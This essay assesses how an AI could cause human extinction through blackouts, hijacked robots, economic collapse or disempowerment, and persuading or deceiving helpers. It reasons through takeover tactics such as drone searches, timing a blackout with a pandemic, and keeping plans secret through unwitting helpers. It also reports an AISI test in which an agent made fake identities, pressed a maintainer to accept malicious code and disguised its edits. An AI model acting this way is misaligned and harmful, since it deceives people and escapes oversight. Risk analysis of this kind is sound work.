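Most of the services a city depends on need electricity. When the power fails, pumps stop delivering water and treatment works stop cleaning it. Petrol stations cannot pump fuel, so lorries stop bringing food. Food in refrigerated warehouses spoils, as do medicines such as insulin. Hospital generators run only until their fuel is gone. According to the 2019 review, people can survive three or four days without water and one or two months without food.

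Short blackouts kill few people, but their death tolls can't be used to estimate how many a long one would kill. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States left 50 million people without power for about a day and contributed to at least 11 deaths, according to a commentary in The Washington Times (2017). At that rate, a year without power across the whole country would kill about 27,000 people. The real number would be vastly higher, because people get through the first day on supplies they already have.

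According to the best-known estimate, a year-long nationwide blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans through "starvation, disease, and societal collapse". Text from a House hearing, reproduced by Energy Skeptic, attributes this estimate to the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulses (EMPs). A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces such a pulse, which can damage electronics and power equipment across a continent.

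Others gave different numbers. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told senators that two estimates put deaths at two-thirds and 90% of the population, Power Magazine reported. Lowell Wood, a member of the commission, testified that deaths would run into "the tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", but added that most Americans would die. His testimony is reprinted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. In the passage quoted in the 2019 review, the commission itself wrote only that "many people will die". The review found no published model behind the 90% figure and could not trace it to a primary source.

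Wood argued that without electricity and fuel the country would miss a harvest and have to live as it did in the 1880s, but without the horses and mules farmers had then. The United States had about 50 million people in 1880, around 15% of its present population. If the land could support only that many people again, about 85% of Americans would die, which is close to the famous figure. Nobody has shown that the estimate came from this kind of reasoning, and the comparison is crude. Farmers today have better seeds and know far more about disease and soil, but fewer than 2% of Americans live on farms, compared with nearly 40% in 1900.

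The premise of a year-long blackout is also disputed. A study by the engineering firm Metatech calculated that one high-altitude nuclear explosion would bring down the entire American grid, while a study by the power industry's research institute found that it would damage only a few scattered transformers. The 2019 review calls the results incompatible and suggests that readers tend to choose between them according to which institution they trust. A critic named Gault thinks the 90% estimate is vastly overstated. The National Interest's *The Threat of EMP Attack is Very Real* defends the estimate against him by arguing that any threat that could kill tens of millions deserves to be taken seriously. That is a good reason to protect the grid, but it isn't evidence for the 90% estimate.

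Research on farming without industry suggests that production would fall less than the 90% figure implies. Moersdorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, modelled the harvests of four major crops after a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure. They estimated that yields would fall by between a third and a half once farmers had used up their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide. People could make up part of the loss by eating crops now used for animal feed or fuel. Moving the food would probably be the harder problem, since a city can starve while grain sits in a silo 200 kilometres away. The number of deaths would depend heavily on how soon people could get some lorries, trains and ships running again.

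An estimate for an EMP may be too high for a cyberattack, which would leave most equipment intact. It could be about right, or even too low, if an AI managed to stop repairs in every country at once for a year, because no country could then send help. Even if the 90% figure held in every country, 830 million people would survive.

### People who already live without a grid

Roughly 700 million people have no electricity at home, most of them in rural sub-Saharan Africa, and many more have it for only part of the day. A worldwide blackout would affect them mainly by interrupting supplies from elsewhere. Many of them buy imported grain or use fertiliser and medicines from distant factories, and some depend on food aid. Millions could die when those supplies stopped.

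It is hard to see how losing a service they never had could kill nearly all of these 700 million people. If 99% of them died, seven million would be left, and to get down to about 5,000 survivors, only one person in 140,000 could live. Moersdorf and colleagues also expect most African countries to lose less of their harvest than Europe or the Americas, because their farmers use less machinery and fertiliser. So the people who depend least on the grid are largely the ones whose food supply would suffer least.

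Secondary disasters would add to the death toll without changing this conclusion. According to the hearing text on Energy Skeptic, nuclear power stations would run out of fuel for their emergency generators after seven days, and their reactors and stored fuel would then melt down and burn, as at Fukushima. That could make large areas dangerous, particularly near the plants. But most reactors are in rich or middle-income countries in the northern hemisphere, far from many of the people who already live without electricity.

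After the blackout, the AI could try to kill the survivors, but it would need some other means to do so, since most of them would be people who can live without machines.

### Robots as a means of attack

Connected robots and vehicles could fill part of this gap, because they can move and act outside the systems that an AI has shut down. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper that shares two authors with the think tank's extinction study, warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The warning covers household robots, driverless cars and drones bought for ordinary purposes. If many of them shared a weakness, an attacker could send them all harmful instructions, which an onboard AI could carry out without further guidance.

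The paper's main example is a coordinated attack by hijacked robots, vehicles and drones on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. About a million people live or work in the area and would be at direct risk from fire, explosions or hazardous chemicals. The attack would disrupt a third of American container shipping and damage a significant part of the country's oil refining. Driverless vehicles would keep emergency services out. Repairs could take longer than people expect if robots have taken over much of the maintenance work by then, because there may not be enough trained humans to do it.

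This would be a terrible attack, but the million people at risk are about 0.012% of humanity, and some of them might survive. RAND presents the scenario as a threat to national security, but adds that robots controlled by AI might also threaten humanity. The scenario also depends on machines that are much more capable and common than today's.

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024, or one for every 1,800 people. Most are arms fixed in place, so a hijacked one can injure somebody nearby but cannot leave the building. Manufacturers shipped somewhat more than 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025, by industry estimates. Small drones are far more numerous, but most can fly for less than an hour. The large totals in the RAND paper are projections that combine driverless vehicles, drones and other mobile robots with very different abilities,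 so they are little help in estimating how many machines could open a door or use a tool.

With many more drones, an AI might be able to find scattered survivors, which it could not do by attacking infrastructure. The Earth has about 130 million square kilometres of land without permanent ice, so each of a million drones would have about 130 square kilometres to search. A drone could probably cover that in a matter of weeks if something kept recharging and repairing it. It would be difficult to keep the drones powered and under control over the whole planet, including places that never had a grid, when the AI had just cut off the power almost everywhere else.

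Vermeer and colleagues propose safeguards that would make such a takeover harder. Robots could accept software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and a human controller could have a separate encrypted channel for stopping them. Designers could also leave out abilities a robot doesn't need, since a hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. The researchers admit that the most useful robots are also the most dangerous to lose control of, and that an outright ban would often mean giving up more than most people would accept. They also argue that the industry is young enough to change its designs cheaply, which will probably not be true once there are hundreds of millions of robots.

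### How far this route goes

An AI that could shut down power and water around the world, and keep them off, might cause civilizational collapse. It would have to overcome manual operation and repair in nearly every country for months. No attack or test has come close to this, but a superintelligence might manage it. Cutting off these services would not by itself kill the hundreds of millions of people who live largely without them. An AI could in principle use robots to hunt down those people, but existing robots are not capable of it.

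The damage would matter more in combination with something that kills people directly. In an engineered pandemic, for example, a blackout would close the laboratories that develop vaccines, overwhelm hospitals and make it difficult to warn people. But it would also ground aircraft and stop most trains, which might slow the disease before it reached remote communities. An AI would therefore have to time the blackout carefully. It would also have to protect its own electricity supply, because many of its data centres would be on the grids it was attacking.

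## Economic disruption, sudden and slow

An AI with access to most of the world's computers could stop people from getting food even without cutting off the electricity, because most people buy what they eat. They need money, a shop that can accept it, and a chain of firms that keeps the shop stocked. Sabotage or error could break these arrangements within days. Alternatively, the economy could keep growing for decades while more and more people lost the ability to earn money from work, until they could neither pay for what they needed nor protect their interests. This slow change is harder to dismiss as a route to extinction than a sudden breakdown, although it is also harder to picture.

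### When payments and supply chains fail

Bank balances, share prices and delivery orders are all data, so an intruder can damage them without reaching a pump or a switch. Mistakes can damage them too. In 2012 a faulty program cost the American trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. An AI might not need to alter any records to cause harm. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's point that even a sound bank will fail if its customers believe it is about to and rush to withdraw their money. Convincing rumours could start such runs in many countries at once.

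If cards and transfers stopped working everywhere, shops could accept only cash, and many people keep very little of it. Wholesalers that could not collect payment would stop delivering, and hauliers would have trouble buying fuel. A city supermarket holds only a few days' worth of most fresh food. Within a week or two, many people would be hungry and some would loot. Drivers would then avoid the worst districts, worsening the shortage there.

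But nothing physical would have broken. The grain would still be in the silos and the lorries would still run, so governments could ration food, order firms to move it and pay for it later. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts world cereal stocks at around 30% of a year's use, or more than three months' supply, though China holds a large part of it. Families on roughly 500 million small farms grow at least some of their own food.

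People also improvise when the systems they rely on fail. In 1970 a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months, and the Irish went on paying each other with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. Shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good. Such judgments would be harder among strangers, especially if an AI were forging messages. In 2017 malware crippled the computers of Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade. Its staff took bookings by hand while the company rebuilt its network, which took about ten days.

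Past depressions, wars and famines have not threatened the species, even when they were severe. During the Great Depression, American output fell by more than a quarter and unemployment reached about 25%, yet life expectancy rose. The Second World War killed perhaps 75 million people, or about 3% of humanity, but the world's population was larger in 1950 than in 1940. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, probably the deadliest on record, killed about 30 million people, around 5% of the country's population. In all these cases farming continued, and most people kept some access to food.

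None of these disasters had an intelligent attacker trying to prolong it in every country. Such an attacker could cut off outside help, as in a worldwide blackout, but would still struggle to stop local barter, such as a farmer trading potatoes for firewood. Even if half of humanity starved, more than four billion people would remain, most of whom would have found a supply of food. A sudden economic breakdown could therefore contribute to civilizational collapse, but there is no obvious way it would kill the people who trade locally or feed themselves.

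### How people could lose their place in the economy

People can also starve while food is available. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, and the economist Amartya Sen argued that the harvest had not been much smaller than usual. On his account, which some historians dispute, wartime inflation had pushed the price of rice beyond what labourers could afford.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how most of humanity could end up in a similar position without any AI plotting against anybody. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. They think this is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, but even more because the systems cannot run without human work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen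 a society without it.

Their argument about the economy runs as follows:

1. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%.
2. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. An AI that was better than people at nearly all intellectual work would leave them with few places to go.
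3. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Companies can copy an AI cheaply and run it without rest, and they owe it no minimum wage.
4. Wages would shrink as a share of income, so a growing part of production would serve whoever, or whatever, still had money to spend.

At first, dividends or state benefits might make people richer than they are today, even as their share of economic power fell. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment begins when people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is still growing. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or firms might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need.

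Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. States funded mainly by oil depend on their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen in other states if most tax comes from the profits of AI. AI could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, those laws might become too complicated for anyone to challenge without another AI.

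Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems wrote, selected and spread ideas among themselves. A small example began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. News stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and users could bring out the same behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of instructions. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted largely because machines could reproduce it easily.

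Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one of these systems corrects another, the problem often moves somewhere else. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but the government gains economic leverage over people who have much less over it. Meanwhile, the companies can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

This is a better argument for disempowerment than for extinction. Kulveit and colleagues argue only briefly that one would lead to the other. They reason that people need a lot of resources to flourish and that the loss of control over those resources would be global and permanent, so it "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an even shorter path, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs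 to people who cannot afford to survive. Neither explains what happens to families who grow their own food and could live without wages. They would be in danger only if somebody took or ruined their land.

### Machines that outbid people for land

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined catastrophes by who, if anyone, intends them. In one of its stories, nobody sets out to destroy humanity. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to regard them as friends. Some countries grant them legal rights. From 2030 robots earn and spend money as legal persons, and they soon produce and consume most of what the world makes. In one region after another, solar panels and other equipment for machines become more profitable than crops. Pollution that is harmless to robots builds up. People protest, and the machines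 kill the violent protesters "as pests". Farming is abandoned worldwide, and within a few years most of the remaining humans die, mainly of starvation.

The dates already look too early, given how few humanoid robots manufacturers ship. The killing of the protesters is also deliberate, though nobody intends the extinction. The economic idea deserves more attention than these details, and rough figures help to test it.

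According to the US Department of Agriculture, American farmers harvest about 180 bushels of maize per acre, or 11.3 tonnes per hectare. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, found that American solar farms whose panels follow the sun generate about 394 megawatt-hours per acre each year, or about 970 per hectare. The prices below are assumptions, but fairly ordinary for the United States.

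| One hectare for one year | Maize | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 11.3 tonnes | 970 megawatt-hours |
| Assumed price | $157 per tonne | $40 per megawatt-hour |
| Revenue | about $1,800 | about $39,000 |

The electricity is worth more than 20 times as much as the maize. That figure compares revenue before costs, and the panels on one hectare cost over half a million dollars. Even so, solar developers can already outbid farmers for some fields, and they often offer American landowners several times the rent that a farmer would pay.

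Nearly all farmland stays in food production because generating the world's electricity takes very little land. The world uses about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, and at the American yield, solar panels could generate that on 32 million hectares, or about 2% of the world's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland. Long before panels covered that much, extra power at midday would be nearly worthless in many places, and some grids already have too much of it on sunny days. Developers also need permits and grid connections. Any serious loss of farmland would raise food prices, and the remaining farmers could then bid more for their fields.

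Machine demand would have to grow enormously to change this. Solar panels on all the world's cropland would generate about 1.55 million terawatt-hours a year, or 50 times as much electricity as the world now uses. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, so their use would have to grow about 3,700-fold, or double roughly 12 times, to reach that level. The agency's projection for 2030 implies a doubling about every five years, so this would take some 60 years at that pace. A self-expanding robot economy might double much faster. But cropland is only about an eighth of the Earth's ice-free land, and deserts are sunnier and usually cheaper, so if cost mattered, machines would probably build there first.

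The calculation also depends on how much people can pay. A hectare of American maize contains enough calories for about 50 people if they eat it directly. To match the revenue from solar panels, each person would have to pay about $780 a year, or a little over $2 a day. Most people in rich countries could easily afford that, but many of the hundreds of millions in extreme poverty could not. If demand from machines raised the price of electricity to ten times today's level, the figure would rise to more than $20 a day, which is more than a large part of humanity could afford.

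However, many of the poorest people own their fields or hold them by custom, and could refuse to sell. Removing them would require a court order or armed force. So market competition could starve people who depend on buying food, but extinction by this route also requires that human property rights fail nearly everywhere.

### Ownership, taxes and votes

People could in principle live well without wages. The profits of AI companies belong to human shareholders, and governments can tax those profits. Providing everyone on Earth with the $780 a year from the maize example would cost about $6.5 trillion, between 5% and 6% of present world output. In an economy ten times larger, it would be less than 1%, unless machine demand had driven up the price of land.

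Shares are very unequally distributed, though, and ownership lasts only as long as a state enforces it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost out to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. This is better evidence for a loss of relative power than for starvation, because the landowners lost political influence but did not go hungry, and many of their families stayed rich.

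Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own, though they expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. An ownership limit would prevent Critch and Tsimerman's robots from buying land in their own name, but a company run by AI could still buy it. The more profit a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, perhaps by keeping a human director who signs whatever the AI decides. A country that restricts AI may also fall behind one that doesn't. These are good reasons to expect weak rules and a loss of human influence. It is less clear why a very rich society would withhold the small share of its output needed to keep people alive, unless those in control had become indifferent or hostile to them.

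People could also use their votes while governments still need their work and taxes. Jedlička thinks that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out most of what people would do to resist. These accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers whom AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

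Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with advanced AI might predict and suppress unrest before it became a threat. But Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. Extinction would require the process to run to its end everywhere, so one large country that kept its farms and could defend its borders would be enough to prevent it.

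### The argument that adoption will be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the economy about as gradually as electricity did. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people use AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Companies have to turn a new capability into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric generators gained little at first. They took about 40 years to rearrange factories around the new source of power, according to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture Narayanan gave in July. He expects the equivalent change for AI to take decades too.

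The two researchers distinguish between having access to AI and making real use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. A company can't safely leave an important job to a system that fails unpredictably. In July Narayanan reported that AI agents had become much more accurate over about two years, but their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

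Slow adoption would rule out the timetable in Critch and Tsimerman's story. It would do much less to weaken the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which assumes gradual change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a slow transformation can still be unlike any that earlier technologies brought about. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that "normal" is the wrong word, because its author understands Narayanan to expect that AI will be able to replace people in much of what they do within a few decades.

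Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they might be wrong, especially if AI systems begin to build better successors (recursive self-improvement). They still think most limits on AI lie outside the software. For example, a cleverer model would not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for ten years. Their case is therefore strongest where progress depends on human institutions, and weakest for an economy in which machines build, supply and manage other machines. Nobody has seen such an economy, so the history of electricity is a limited guide to how fast one could grow.

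### Jobs and the use of AI in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4%, the lowest rate since January 2025, as 178,000 people left the workforce. Employers had added an average of 70,000 jobs a month during the year, up from 9,700 in 2025 but well below the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024. Hourly pay had risen only 3% in a year, the smallest increase in almost six years. Economists warned against reading much into a single month, because the government often revises these figures heavily.

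The AI boom is currently creating some manual jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reported that spending on data centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after both cut jobs in 2025. Samuel Tombs, an economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, expected overall job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because of higher interest rates and companies' use of AI for work that people had done.

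Many people use AI without relying on it for much of their work. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, in *AI as Normal Technology*, used older figures showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those shares have probably risen since. Software engineers had adopted AI quickly by July 2026, but Narayanan thought even their industry had not really begun to reorganise around it. He also pointed out that the number of human translators had stayed roughly stable, although AI translation had come close to human quality nearly a decade earlier.

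Narayanan and Kapoor would predict healthy employment figures, but such figures don't count against Kulveit and colleagues either, because in their simplified model wages rise early in automation and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. A lasting fall in workers' share of income would be a more useful warning than one bad month of hiring, though it would be evidence only of disempowerment, not of extinction. US payroll figures cover a country with about 4% of humanity, and no payroll figure can show whether a future government would let people starve or whether anyone would drive subsistence farmers off their land.

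## Persuading, paying and deceiving people

People can do physical tasks that an AI cannot do through a network, such as carrying a parcel or repairing a pump. Some have access or authority that it lacks, such as a key to a laboratory or command of troops. They can also help hide a plan, because a delivery that a known employee signs for attracts less attention than one that nobody can explain. But RAND's condition that an AI must win helpers without being discovered is hard to meet, since any helper might tell someone.

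### What kind of help, and how much

An AI could get people to help by persuading them that its project was good, paying them, deceiving them about its purpose, or threatening them. Persuasion and payment seem unlikely to work well on people who know the aim is human extinction, since they would die too. Someone who is threatened knows something is wrong and may go to the police, although blackmail victims often stay silent to protect their secrets.

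Deception avoids these problems because the helper doesn't have to accept the aim. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by wiping a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were taking part in a television prank. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with computer-generated copies of colleagues. People planned both crimes, but an AI could tell similar lies.

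The routes to extinction also differ in how many people would have to cooperate.

| Route | Whose help it would need | Could the helpers be unaware of the aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | A few laboratory workers and couriers | Possibly |
| Long worldwide blackout | Few people to start it, but misled officials and repair crews in many countries to prolong it | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Officials and crews who can order or carry out a launch | They would know they were launching weapons, but might think they were under attack |
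| Release of powerful greenhouse gases | A large industrial workforce, and governments that do not intervene | The workers could be |
| Seizing one country and building robots there | Senior officials, and a population that obeys them | For a time |
| Gradual disempowerment | Whole populations, which need only accept each step | Yes, since nobody need have such an aim |

Spreading a disease seems to require the fewest human helpers, which may be one reason so many scenarios start with a disease. Causing extinction with greenhouse gases would take a few hundred million tonnes of chemicals, by Vermeer's estimate in Scientific American, and a handful of people could not make nearly that much.

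The forum essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI takes power in one country, perhaps by advising a politician who wins an election or by staging a coup. It rules through human puppets, because nobody would knowingly accept an AI ruler, and has robots build more robots until it can attack everyone else. The essay suggests that the AI could not easily take power everywhere at once, because the method would differ by country. A secret adviser might be enough in North Korea, while the United States would need an elected puppet.

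### How far a conversation can move opinion

Most evidence on AI persuasion concerns the general public and political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o, shifted ratings almost 12 points further than in a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

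Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. That information consisted of the person's stated view, their reasons for it and a few details such as age and party. An AI that could read somebody's private messages would have far more information, so the result is a poor guide to what wide digital access would add.

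Views about candidates are harder to shift. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, review an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained after a month. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though it was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and voters outside an experiment can end the chat whenever they like.

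Not every comparison has favoured AI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), talking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed people's views no more than watching a 30- to 60-second campaign video did, and slightly less on one measure. That model is now several generations old, and newer models have beaten much stronger human opponents.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm,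 who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years.

| Test | Human persuaders' effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions, against elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Opinions, against professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
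| Share of the £1 bonus donated, against canvassers | 6.6 points | 14.7 points |
| Opinions 5 to 10 months later, all human persuaders | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero | 1.5 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount it can write. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A plan that took years would therefore need repeated conversations, and people might not agree to them without being paid, as the participants in these experiments were.

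The most worrying result about deception may be that participants could hardly tell when a claim was false. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. But these were strangers discussing public policy, and a laboratory worker would be much more likely to notice a false claim about their own speciality.

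### From a petition to mass killing

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

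If that pattern holds more widely, an AI would most easily mobilise people who already wanted what it asked for, and almost nobody wants human extinction. Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and people could donate at most £1 to Save the Children. Nobody could ethically test whether an AI can talk people into knowingly helping with mass murder, and there is no sensible way to extrapolate an answer from a petition about child poverty.

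Some routes to extinction might need only the few people who want it. If one person in a million would knowingly help, that would be about 8,300 people worldwide, and Aum Shinrikyo shows that such people can organise. An AI that contacted strangers at random would alarm many other people before it found them. One that could read private messages might identify them first, so wide digital access could matter more here than skill at arguing. It would still have to find people with the right skills and jobs, and police would already be watching some of them.

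People also obey authorities. In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers followed orders to give a protesting stranger what they apparently believed were shocks of up to 450 volts. In another, the experimenter left the room and gave the orders by telephone, and only 9 of 40 went that far. Critics have questioned how many of the volunteers believed the shocks were real. An AI would usually give orders remotely, like the experimenter on the telephone, but it could imitate the voice of someone the listener already obeyed.

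States have found thousands of ordinary people willing to take part in mass killing, but the killers expected to survive and their victims belonged to some other group. An AI might exploit this by telling each government that the AI was helping it build a weapon against a rival. The officials would know that the work was lethal but be wrong about who would die. None of the persuasion experiments involved people with that kind of responsibility, who follow procedures and are watched by advisers and rivals.

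### The software maintainer who refused

A case from July 2026 is closer to an attempt to win over one useful person. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to solve a hacking challenge with internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

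In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. After someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to people to get them, or their AI tools, to run the code. One recipient was suspicious and opened the material only inside an isolated system.

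Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own test design, because some misconfigured instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed. AISI can't say how far the agent understood that the people were real. That makes its intent harder to judge, though the effect on a maintainer who believed it would have been the same.

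Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%, included at least one unauthorised action. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. The activity went on from 25 to 28 July, until AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped all the tests within about an hour.

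The attempt failed, but its target was someone whose job included looking for bad code. Approving a software change is also a small favour compared with helping to do something that would kill people. Still, AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier. A more capable agent might write a more convincing story or choose a more tired reviewer.

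### How long helpers could keep the secret

Suppose that each person who knows about a plan has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, whether by confessing, boasting or leaving a document on a train. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* helpers exposes it within a year is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

With 10 helpers this comes to about 10%, and with 300 to about 95%. More years raise the risk in the same way as more helpers, so 10 helpers over five years are as risky as 50 over one year, at about 39%. A plan that needs hundreds of people who know its purpose would probably not stay secret for long.

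The result depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is an assumption. At 0.1%, 300 helpers would have about a 26% chance of exposing the plan in a year. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, with tens of thousands of staff, for about 15 years before a senior scientist defected in 1989 and described it to the British. If 30,000 people had each had a 1% yearly chance of exposing it, there would have been about 300 leaks a year. But many of the staff did not know the full purpose of their work, and the state could imprison those who talked. An AI that had to stay hidden could do that only if it secretly controlled a government.

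An AI's plan could also succeed even if a helper exposes it. A report that an AI is planning to kill everyone may not be believed, especially if the AI can discredit it or flood the police with similar reports. But leaks may come in clusters, because one frightened helper can persuade others to talk.

### Helpers who do not know what they are helping

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop, thinks an AI would not need willing accomplices. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026, he pointed out that many scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. He said he could easily imagine a much smarter and more strategic system spreading a deadly virus by "tricking a human into building it and releasing it".

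This makes a plan easier to keep secret because people cannot reveal a plan they don't know about. Imagine a project with 300 helpers, only 10 of whom know its purpose. If each of the other 290 has a 0.01% yearly chance of working it out and reporting it, the chance of exposure within a year falls from 95% to about 12%. If only the AI knows, the chance is about 3%. An AI would have an advantage over human conspirators, who usually need several people to understand a complicated plan well enough to direct it.

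Unwitting helpers have no reason to keep quiet. A technician who thinks the work is ordinary research may mention it to colleagues, order supplies under their own name and ask a supervisor about anything odd, and each of these gives someone else a chance to notice. Dividing the work into small tasks hides its purpose from each worker, but it also creates more orders and deliveries for outsiders to question. The AI would need a convincing explanation for each one, and the explanations would have to be consistent in case the helpers talked to each other.

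Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, gives more weight to these outside checks. In the same Scripps News article, he noted that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available, yet the weapons are rare, which he credited to regulations, law enforcement and control of the supply chain. These probably help a lot, but another reason is that few people want to make such weapons. Aum Shinrikyo managed to produce a nerve agent in the 1990s despite the controls of the time. Making a disease would involve its own laboratory problems, even with a cooperative scientist.

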